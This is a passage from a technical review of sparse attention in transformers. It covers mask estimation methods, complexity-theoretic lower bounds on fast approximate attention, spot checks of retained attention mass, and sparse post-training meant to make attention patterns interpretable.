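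ZHA leaves the weights unchanged, so the same mask can describe both the sparse model and the dense original. When the model runs with ZHA switched on, the mask is an exact record of which keys it attended to. For the dense original, the mask is an estimate. A researcher can check it by running the dense model on a text short enough to make this practical and measuring how much attention mass the mask retains. Because the two versions share weights, their outputs differ only because of the dropped keys and the effects of dropping them on later layers.

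None of the papers on these four designs uses the selections to study how a model reasons or retrieves, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Lufkin and colleagues come closest. They trace one head's search down the tree as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes the first digit of an answer, once in a text with a single needle and once in a text with many similar needles. The search opens more branches when there are distractors, but both times it ends at the chunk that holds the right needle. They chose one head, one layer and one step to illustrate the mechanism, and did not test whether the answer depends on the head selecting that chunk.

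DSA would allow such a test with little extra work. A researcher could exclude the needle's tokens from the selection in one layer, let the next-ranked tokens replace them, and see whether the model still answers correctly. The model would still attend to 2,048 tokens, as in training, so a wrong answer would be less likely to result from unfamiliar input than if the researcher blocked attention in a dense model.

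## What no sub-quadratic method can guarantee

HiP can miss an isolated key that holds most of a query's weight, and ZHA can miss a key that none of its reference queries favours. In *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) prove that no sub-quadratic method can avoid such misses on every input, provided that a standard assumption of complexity theory is true.

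### The main theorem

The theorem is about methods that take the queries, keys and values of *T* tokens and must return the head's output with every entry within an error η of the exact value. The entries of the queries and keys lie between −*B* and *B*, and those of the values between 0 and 1.

A guarantee is useful only if η is less than 1/2. The output is an average of values between 0 and 1, so it also lies in that range, and a program that ignores its input and prints 1/2 everywhere is never off by more than 1/2.

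Haverbeck and colleagues consider a head dimension *d* of order log *T* and entries of order √(log *T*). They show that for any η below 1/2 and any constant *q* above 0, no algorithm can meet the guarantee on all inputs in time $T^{2-q}$, which computer scientists call truly sub-quadratic. Raising the allowed error from 0.01 to 0.49 therefore doesn't make a truly sub-quadratic guarantee possible. The theorem rules out a running time of $T^{1.9}$ but not a twentieth of *T*², so methods such as SampleAttention that only reduce the constant factor are still possible.

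The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which is about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula has *N* true-or-false variables and a list of clauses that must all be true, each with at most *k* variables, such as "*x*₁ or *x*₇ or not *x*₄". Trying every choice of values takes 2^*N* rounds. Faster algorithms exist for each *k*, but their advantage shrinks as *k* grows. Under the hypothesis, this advantage shrinks toward zero, so a running time such as $2^{0.99N}$ is too short once *k* is large enough. Nobody has proved the hypothesis, which is a stronger claim than the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

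### How attention reveals a close pair

The closest-pair problem links formulas to attention. Take two sets of *n* strings of zeros and ones, each of length order log *n*. The task is to find a pair, one string from each set, that differs in the fewest possible places, or in at most 1 + ε times that many. Comparing all pairs takes about *n*² steps. Rubinstein proved in 2018 that, if the hypothesis is true, no single truly sub-quadratic running time is enough for every ε.

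Haverbeck and colleagues turn this problem into an attention problem as follows:

1. They extend each string with its opposite, so that 011 becomes 011100. Every string then has equally many zeros and ones, and the dot product of two strings is higher the fewer places they differ in.
2. They make the first set of strings into queries and the second set into keys, and give each of these keys the value 1.
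3. They add *n* dummy keys, which have a score of 0 for every query and the value 0.
4. They pick a distance *t*, then shift and scale the scores. A pair that differs in at most *t* places now scores at least 2 log *n*, and a pair that differs in at least (1 + ε)*t* places scores at most −log *n*.

The output for a query is the share of its weight that goes to real keys. With *n* = 1,000, the exponentials add up to:

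| | Real keys | Dummy keys | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string within distance *t* exists | At least 1,000,000 | 1,000 | At least 0.999 |
| All strings are at least (1 + ε)*t* away | At most 1 | 1,000 | At most 0.001 |

An approximation with an error of 0.49 still gives more than 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.5 in the second, so it shows which string in the first set has a close partner. Comparing that string with the second set finds the partner in *n* more steps. Repeating the test for each distance takes on the order of log *n* runs. If attention took truly sub-quadratic time, the whole search would too, which contradicts Rubinstein's result.

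The scores only need to reach about 2 log *n*. Haverbeck and colleagues divide dot products by *d* instead of √*d*, so a score is an average of products of two entries, and entries of order √(log *n*) are large enough. The construction has no causal mask, but it would still work with one. If the keys come first in the text and the queries follow, the query tokens can have keys and values of zero, which makes them additional dummies.

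### Earlier lower bounds

Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, had already reduced a closest-pair problem to attention, with head dimension and entries of the same order. In their construction, a close pair changes the output only slightly, so only an extremely accurate method would reveal it. Their theorem rules out an error of $T^{-C}$ for some constant *C*, and the formulas in the proof make *C* larger than 80. At 100,000 tokens, that is an error below $10^{-400}$. The theorem does not rule out a method accurate to three decimal places, which would be enough in practice.

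Haverbeck and colleagues also compare their result with two theorems that Gupta and colleagues published in 2026. The first shows that no sub-quadratic method can guarantee even a constant error, but only when the entries of queries and keys grow as a power of *T*, which is unrealistic. The second covers entries of order √(log *T*) and again rules out only guarantees of extreme precision.

### The theorem about finding keys

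A mask doesn't have to reproduce the head's output. It only has to contain the right keys, which could be an easier problem. Some queries also have no good small mask, because they spread their weight evenly, and it would be unfair to count those as failures. Haverbeck and colleagues therefore state a separate problem for sparse attention:

- The method first receives *T* keys and may spend any polynomial amount of time on them, for example $T^{10}$ steps, to build an index.
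- It then receives one query, with the promise that at least one key holds a share α or more of that query's weight.
- It must return a set of keys that together hold at least α.

Scoring every key or returning all of them would solve this, but both take time proportional to *T*. The theorem shows that for every α between 0 and 1, and however large the polynomial, no method can answer each query in time $T^{1-q}$ on all inputs, again with *d* of order log *T* and entries of order √(log *T*). Writing out the answer counts towards the time, so a method that fast could return at most about $T^{1-q}$ keys.

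The first reduction does not prove this, because many strings may be about equally close to the query, and they would then share the weight and break the promise. Haverbeck and colleagues solve this by adding a random bonus to each key's score, so that occasionally one close key leads all the others by 2 log *T*. With 1,000 keys, each other key then has at most a millionth of the leader's weight, and all 999 together have less than a thousandth. Such a lead is rare in any one copy of the keys, so they make many copies with fresh bonuses. The number of copies grows so slowly with *T* that searching them all would still take less than linear time.

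In the cases the proof relies on, one key thus holds all but 1/*T* of the weight, and a fast method still can't be sure of finding it. This is an extreme version of the planted passkey that HiP often missed at 128,000 tokens. So even when a head's attention is concentrated, a fast search isn't necessarily reliable. For example, the power-law growth that Lufkin and colleagues measured is evidence that fairly small masks exist, but a search needs some further regularity to find them. HiP relies on neighbouring keys having similar scores, and ZHA relies on new queries resembling its reference queries.

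The theorem covers queries that arrive one at a time, as in decode. In prefill, all queries are available in advance, which might help the method. However, the closest-pair problem is also hard when all queries are given in advance, and the same argument appears to apply.

A small change to the first construction suggests that checking a mask is as hard as finding one. The change replaces the *n* dummy keys with a single dummy whose exponential is *n*, and the mask keeps only this dummy. The mask then retains nearly all of the weight if no string is close to the query, and almost none if one is. A fast test that always distinguished good masks from bad ones would therefore solve the closest-pair problem. Haverbeck and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it explains why a dependable check on a query has to read that query's whole row.

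### Guarantees for small entries

Fast methods can still have guarantees if the inputs meet some condition. Alman and Song prove that attention takes near-linear time when *d* is at most of order log *T* and the entries grow more slowly than √(log *T*). Their algorithm replaces the exponential with a polynomial. If queries and keys are single numbers and the scores are small, then $e^{qk}\approx 1+qk+\tfrac12q^2k^2$, and

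$$\sum_j e^{qk_j}v_j\approx\sum_j v_j+q\sum_j k_jv_j+\frac{q^2}{2}\sum_j k_j^2v_j$$

The three sums on the right don't depend on the query. The program computes them once and reuses them for all *T* queries, so it never needs the table of scores. Larger scores need a higher-degree polynomial, and with vectors instead of single numbers, the number of sums soon becomes unmanageable.

This guarantee is useless for making masks. The algorithm returns the head's output without identifying any keys, and small entries keep the weight spread over many keys. If all scores lie between −2 and 2, no key can have more than $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of another. Among 100,000 keys, one key can then hold at most about 0.05 percent of the weight, and the top 1,000 keys at most 36 percent. For one key to hold half of the weight, its score must be about 11.5 higher than a typical key's.

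Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues report in *Support Basis* that the assumption of small entries rarely holds in real models, and they propose an algorithm that does not need it.

### HyperAttention and half-space reporting

HyperAttention (Han et al., 2024) allows large scores. It uses hashing to find pairs of queries and keys that point in similar directions, and estimates the rest by sampling. Its near-linear running time depends on no key drawing heavy weight from a large share of the queries, and on the sums of the exponentials left after removing the largest entries not differing too much between queries. An attention sink violates the first condition, so a program would have to handle the sink's column separately.

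*HSR-Enhanced Sparse Attention Acceleration* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a data structure from geometry to find every key that scores above a chosen threshold. For a given query, the keys whose dot product with it exceeds the threshold all lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The data structure arranges the keys in a tree and returns exactly those in the half-space, so unlike HiP, it can't miss one.

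An exact report also helps interpretability because it limits how much weight the mask can have dropped. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the search reports a single key with a score of 13.8, whose exponential is about a million. Each of the other 100,000 keys scores below 0 and so adds less than 1 to the total. A researcher then knows, without examining those keys, that the reported key holds more than 90 percent of the weight.

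The difficulty is the head dimension, which Chen and colleagues assume to be a small constant. The data structure comes in two versions:

| | Time to build | Time per query, besides listing the keys |
|---|---|---|
| For prefill | *T* log *T* | $T^{1-1/\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ |
| For decode | $T^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ | log *T* |

Llama 3.1 8B has a head dimension of 128, so ⌊*d*/2⌋ is 64. At *T* = 100,000 tokens, the prefill version saves a factor of $T^{1/64}$, or 1.2, before any overhead. Building the decode version would take on the order of $10^{320}$ steps. The method doesn't contradict the theorem on finding keys, because the building time is no longer polynomial in *T* when *d* is of order log *T*.

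Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that $T^{4/5}$ keys pass it, which is 10,000 keys when $T$ is 100,000. Their bound on the error requires "massive activation", meaning the kept keys score far above the rest. For instance, if every kept key scores at least 6.9 higher than each of the other 90,000, the mask drops less than 1 percent of the weight. Whether a given head meets this condition again depends on the data.

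In another experiment, three models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters processed 32,768 tokens of essays and then attended only to their highest-scoring keys. Perplexity rose markedly only with fewer than 16 keys per query. This is good evidence that a few keys are enough to predict ordinary prose, but the experiment did not test how fast the data structure finds them.

### How far the theorems reach

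The theorems show that a fast method must fail on some worst-case input, and the proof builds its inputs from a hard problem about binary strings. A trained model's queries and keys come from text and may never look like those inputs. So a fast method could still work on every document it is ever given without contradicting the theorems.

The lower bounds are asymptotic. Each holds for suitable constants in the head dimension and the size of the entries, but without usable values for those constants, it implies nothing definite about a head with *d* = 128 at 100,000 tokens. The positive results don't settle that case either. If *d* stays fixed as the number of tokens *T* grows, *d* eventually becomes small compared with log *T*, and near-linear algorithms then exist as long as the entries are at most of order √(log *T*). But the natural logarithm of *T* reaches 128 only when *T* exceeds $10^{55}$.

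The proofs all assume an unproven hypothesis. If it were false, they would fail, but that alone wouldn't provide a fast algorithm.

A fast mask's accuracy depends on the text and the attention head. Haverbeck and colleagues point out that the growing variety of uses makes it difficult to test approximations exhaustively or to verify the conditions they depend on. A good score on RULER is weak evidence that a mask will be accurate on a novel or a legal contract, so it's better to measure its accuracy on the text under study.

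### A spot check on sampled rows

A researcher can check a mask without computing the whole attention pattern. After the fast method produces a mask for a head, the researcher draws *m* queries at random and computes their exact attention weights over all earlier keys. For each query, the sum of the weights on the keys that the mask keeps is the exact retained mass. The check takes at most *mT* dot products, and about half as many under a causal mask, so for a fixed *m* the number of dot products grows only linearly with the length of the text.

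For a text of 100,000 tokens and a sample of 500 queries, the check needs about 25 million dot products per head, compared with 5 billion for dense attention. If the sampled queries retain 93 percent of their weight on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is 12/√500, or 0.54 points, so the average over all 100,000 queries is probably between 92 and 94 percent. If the spread is unknown, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, still puts the sample average within about 6 points of the true one with 95 percent confidence, for any head and any text. This doesn't conflict with the theorems, because it concerns the average over queries, not every query.

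Retained mass on the same 500 rows can look high because of a sink, so the researcher should also compute it without the sink's weight. The rows also show which keys the mask missed, and whether these were isolated or next to keys it kept.

Rare failures are the blind spot. If a mask is bad for only a few queries, the sample will probably contain none of them:

| Queries with a bad mask, out of 100,000 | Chance that a sample of 500 misses all of them |
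|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 1 | 99.5% |

If the mask looks fine for all 500 sampled queries, the researcher can be 95 percent confident only that it is bad for fewer than about 600 queries in the text. The retrieval of a planted fact may depend on just a few queries, and the average would hardly change if the mask failed for all of them. A 95 percent chance of catching at least one of ten bad queries requires a sample of about 26,000, which takes a quarter of the computation of dense attention. Adding the tokens of the question and the answer to the sample takes far less.

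If the method pruned earlier layers in the same run, as Stream may do, the exact rows describe the pruned model. To check the mask against the original model, the researcher needs the queries and keys from a dense run.

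## Training a model to attend to few tokens

Every method for estimating a dense model's masks has to guess which of its many links matter. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tune a pretrained model with a penalty on every link it uses, until less than half a percent of the links remain. They want an attention pattern that people can read, whereas DeepSeek retrained a model to attend sparsely for speed.

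Two small models that learned to add two-digit numbers illustrate the idea. In the ordinary model, information about each digit spreads over all the tokens. In the model trained with the penalty, each digit of the answer attends to the matching input digits in the first layer, and the second layer computes any carry.

### A gate on every link

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a penalty on the weights would leave many small ones that still carry information. Cutting off small weights after training is also unreliable. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), a paper on a model that predicts how objects in a scene will move, points out that a head can use a link between two tokens at any weight above zero. The head may give irrelevant tokens more weight than the one it needs, and a threshold would then keep the wrong links.

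SPARTAN therefore puts a gate on each link, and Draye and colleagues adopt the same design. The gate $A_{ij}$ is 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and the model draws it at random with a probability that depends on the dot product of the query and the key:

$$P(A_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,p_{ij}\,v_j$$

A dot product of 4 opens the gate 98 percent of the time, 0 opens it half the time, and −6 opens it 0.25 percent of the time. The weights $p_{ij}$ are the usual softmax weights, so the pretrained model's parameters work unchanged. A random choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation (the Gumbel-softmax trick) to estimate how each parameter affects the gates.

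Softmax depends only on the differences between a query's scores, but the gates depend on the scores themselves. If no token is relevant to a query, the model can lower all of that query's dot products to close every gate. The head then outputs nothing for that query, without needing an attention sink.

A key with a closed gate still affects the attention weights, because the formula applies the gates after softmax and closed keys count in the total that the weights are divided by. A head with *d* = 64 divides dot products by 8 before softmax. If one open key has a dot product of 8 and 1,000 closed keys have −8, the open key's exponential is 2.7 and the closed keys' exponentials add up to 368, so the open key gets a weight of only 0.7 percent. With a dot product of 80, it would get 98 percent. The closed keys pass on no content, but they can reduce how much the open key passes on. In DSA,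 by contrast, an unselected token does not affect the weights.

### Holding the loss near the dense model's

The expected number of open gates in a layer is the sum of their probabilities. Training minimises this number over all layers $\ell$, on the condition that the model's ordinary prediction loss, the cross-entropy CE, stays at or below a target τ:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_\ell \mathbb E|A_\ell|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}\le\tau,\qquad \mathbb E|A_\ell|=\sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$$

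Here θ stands for the model's parameters. To enforce the condition, training adds a multiplier λ:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_\theta\ \Big[\sum_\ell \mathbb E|A_\ell|+\lambda\,(\mathrm{CE}-\tau)\Big]$$

The program updates θ and λ in turn. λ rises when the loss is above the target, which gives prediction more weight, and falls when the loss is below it, so the program closes more gates. Lei and colleagues chose this scheme because a fixed penalty that is slightly too strong can close every gate. Draye and colleagues also train the sparse model to match the original's predicted probabilities, which makes training more stable.

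The training targets allowed a slightly higher loss than the original models had, although the abstract describes the original loss as retained. For GPT-2 the target was 3.50 against an original loss of 3.48, and for OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it was 2.29 against 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. A rise of 0.02 means the model assigns about 2 percent less probability to the correct next token, and a rise of 0.04 means about 4 percent less. On some of the benchmarks that OLMo's developers used for the original model, the sparse version largely kept its performance.

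### How many links remain

| Model | Window in tokens | Links left | Links per query in one head, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 64 | 0.22% | 0.07 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 512 | 0.44% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8,192 | About 0.4% | About 16 |

The last column treats the percentages as shares of the pairs the causal mask permits. If they are shares of the full square, the averages are twice as high. In GPT-2, most queries in most heads use no link. Draye and colleagues point out that top-k selection cannot represent this, because even *k* = 1 gives every query one link. A Stream mask has the same limitation.

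The table's results are less encouraging for long texts, because the share of links left hardly changes while the window grows 128-fold. The number of links per query therefore grows almost in proportion to the window, and if that continued, the whole mask would grow with the square of the text's length. The table can't establish a trend, because it compares three different models with different loss targets. Measurements of dense attention by Lufkin and colleagues also suggest slower growth.

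### Smaller circuits

A circuit is a set of components, such as heads and the connections between them, that can perform a task without the rest of the model. To find circuits, Draye and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity in another. For example, a model that reads "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" should continue with a number from 64 to 99. In the corrupted prompt, the first year is 1301. Patching one head with its activity on the corrupted prompt shows how much that head contributes to the model's preference for a correct answer.

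They ranked the components by this effect, kept the top ones and froze all the others at zero or at their average activity. The circuit's size is the number of components needed to recover 90 percent of the model's preference. Besides the comparison of years, the tasks were:

- copying a string of letters;
- naming the right person after a text such as "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to";
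- for OLMo, completing the documentation of a Python function.

The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. Part of the reduction in connections follows from the training, since a head whose gates are all closed passes nothing on and its connections can't matter. But the sparse model still has to solve the task with the few connections it has left, so the reduction isn't only a by-product of closing gates. Like Stream's output test, this procedure shows that the kept components are sufficient, but not that each one is necessary.

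Sparse GPT-2 did need more heads than the original in one case, comparing years, when Draye and colleagues ranked components by their average effect over many prompts instead of separately for each prompt. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different instances of the task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found this problem in ordinary models. When they tested GPT-2 on matching verbs to their subjects, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. They also found no strong evidence that sparse training helps enough. A small circuit from one prompt may therefore explain little beyond how the model handles that wording.

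Sparsity in a model's weights, rather than in its attention links, has had mixed effects on circuit size. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero. On 20 simple Python tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports the opposite for image models with most of their weights pruned. Counting only heads and MLP units, a circuit took up 7.3 percent of the dense model and 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more of the pruned ones. Together, the results suggest that how a model becomes sparse matters more than the share of weights that are zero.

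### What travels along a link

An open gate shows which position a head read, but the vector at that position may already hold information from other tokens. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* found only a weak relationship between an input token and the model's internal vector at the same position on three text classification tasks, whether or not the attention was sparse.

Draye and colleagues address this with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for the MLP layers that expresses their output as a sum of features. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how sparse GPT-2 completes *The opposite of "large" is "* with "small". After pruning, 82 features remained, mostly in four groups, including one for size and one for opposition. Only a few heads contributed much to the connection between the last token and "large", and these heads attended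 almost exclusively to that word. In a dense model, dozens of heads can contribute to one connection. This is only one short prompt, but it shows how a sparse mask and a list of features can complement each other.

### The long-context run

The windows of 64 and 512 tokens are far too short to study long texts, so Draye and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, on 5 billion tokens with a window of 8,192 tokens. They tested it on needle and passkey retrieval.

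Retrieval needs a separate test because the condition on the loss limits only the average. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a distant fact, and removing the link to that fact raises the loss on that token from 0.1 to 5. The average loss rises by only about 0.005, an eighth of the slack in OLMo's target. The penalty could therefore remove a rare but important link with little effect on the average loss.

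Keeping 0.4 percent of the links in a text of 8,192 tokens leaves about 134,000 per head, or 69 million across the model's 512 heads. A program can store them as pairs of positions in about 275 megabytes, compared with 69 gigabytes for the full patterns. No one can read that many links, so a researcher would still need to choose which heads and queries to examine.

Draye and colleagues call windows of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge. The original Llama 3.2 1B accepts up to 128,000 tokens, 16 times as many as the sparse version. Training on the same 5 billion tokens with a 128,000-token window would take 16 times as many query-key comparisons.

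### Every score is still computed

The gates don't reduce the number of comparisons, because the model has to compute a dot product for each pair of tokens to decide whether that pair's gate is open. Draye and colleagues run the sparse layers with a program called Splash Attention, which adapts FlashAttention to compute the gates during the attention calculation. Time therefore still grows quadratically with context length in both training and use. Training also has to add up the opening probabilities of all pairs to compute the penalty.

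The method therefore reduces how much a researcher has to read but leaves the amount of computation unchanged. A fast search such as HiP's might help, but it would have to estimate the softmax total as well as find the open gates, because that total also includes keys whose gates are closed.

Training takes far more computation than making a mask with Stream. It took roughly 14 days, on one H100 graphics processor for GPT-2 and on eight for OLMo. A researcher needs to train each model only once, and then gets the links for every new text from an ordinary run.

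### Whether the sparse model explains the original

The open gates form a native mask, so, like DSA's selections, they are an exact record of only the trained model, not the original. Fine-tuning keeps the average loss and predicted probabilities close to the original model's, but the addition example shows that two models can reach the same answers in quite different ways.

Draye and colleagues describe the effect of their training in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They call sparsity a tool for "surfacing the minimal functional backbone underlying model behaviour", which implies that the structure already existed. In one version of the paper, they also say that the pretrained model reorganises its connectivity, which implies that training created at least part of the structure. The copying task supports the first description, because the sparse model solves it with induction heads,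 which researchers first found in ordinary transformers.

An overlap test like the one Draye and colleagues run on the dense and sparse models can answer only part of the question. A head that appears in both circuits may still attend to different tokens in each, and a head that appears only in the dense circuit may be a redundant copy of one that the sparse model kept.

For a more direct test, Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model together with bridges, which are learned maps that translate its internal activity into that of an existing dense model and back. They then changed one feature in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense one. They first altered the feature that records whether a string of code opened with a single or a double quotation mark, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other kind. In the second case, they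 made a line that began with "return" look like one that began with "while", and the dense model became more likely to predict the colon that should follow "while", though the shift was less steep. The sparse model's features therefore had some influence on the dense model's behaviour. Both cases come from models with four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Sparse post-training allows a simpler version of this test because both models have the same layers and heads. A researcher could identify the links that the sparse model uses to retrieve a needle, cut the same links in the dense model, and, as a separate control, cut an equal number of other links. If only the first cut made the dense model fail, those links would be necessary for its retrieval. If neither cut did, the dense model might use a different route or have a backup, and cutting larger groups of links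 could help distinguish these cases.

The worry matters less if people use the sparse model in place of the original, because an explanation of the sparse model then doesn't have to hold for the original. Draye and colleagues argue for building interpretability into a model's design. To replace the original on long texts, a sparse model would first have to work beyond 8,192 tokens.
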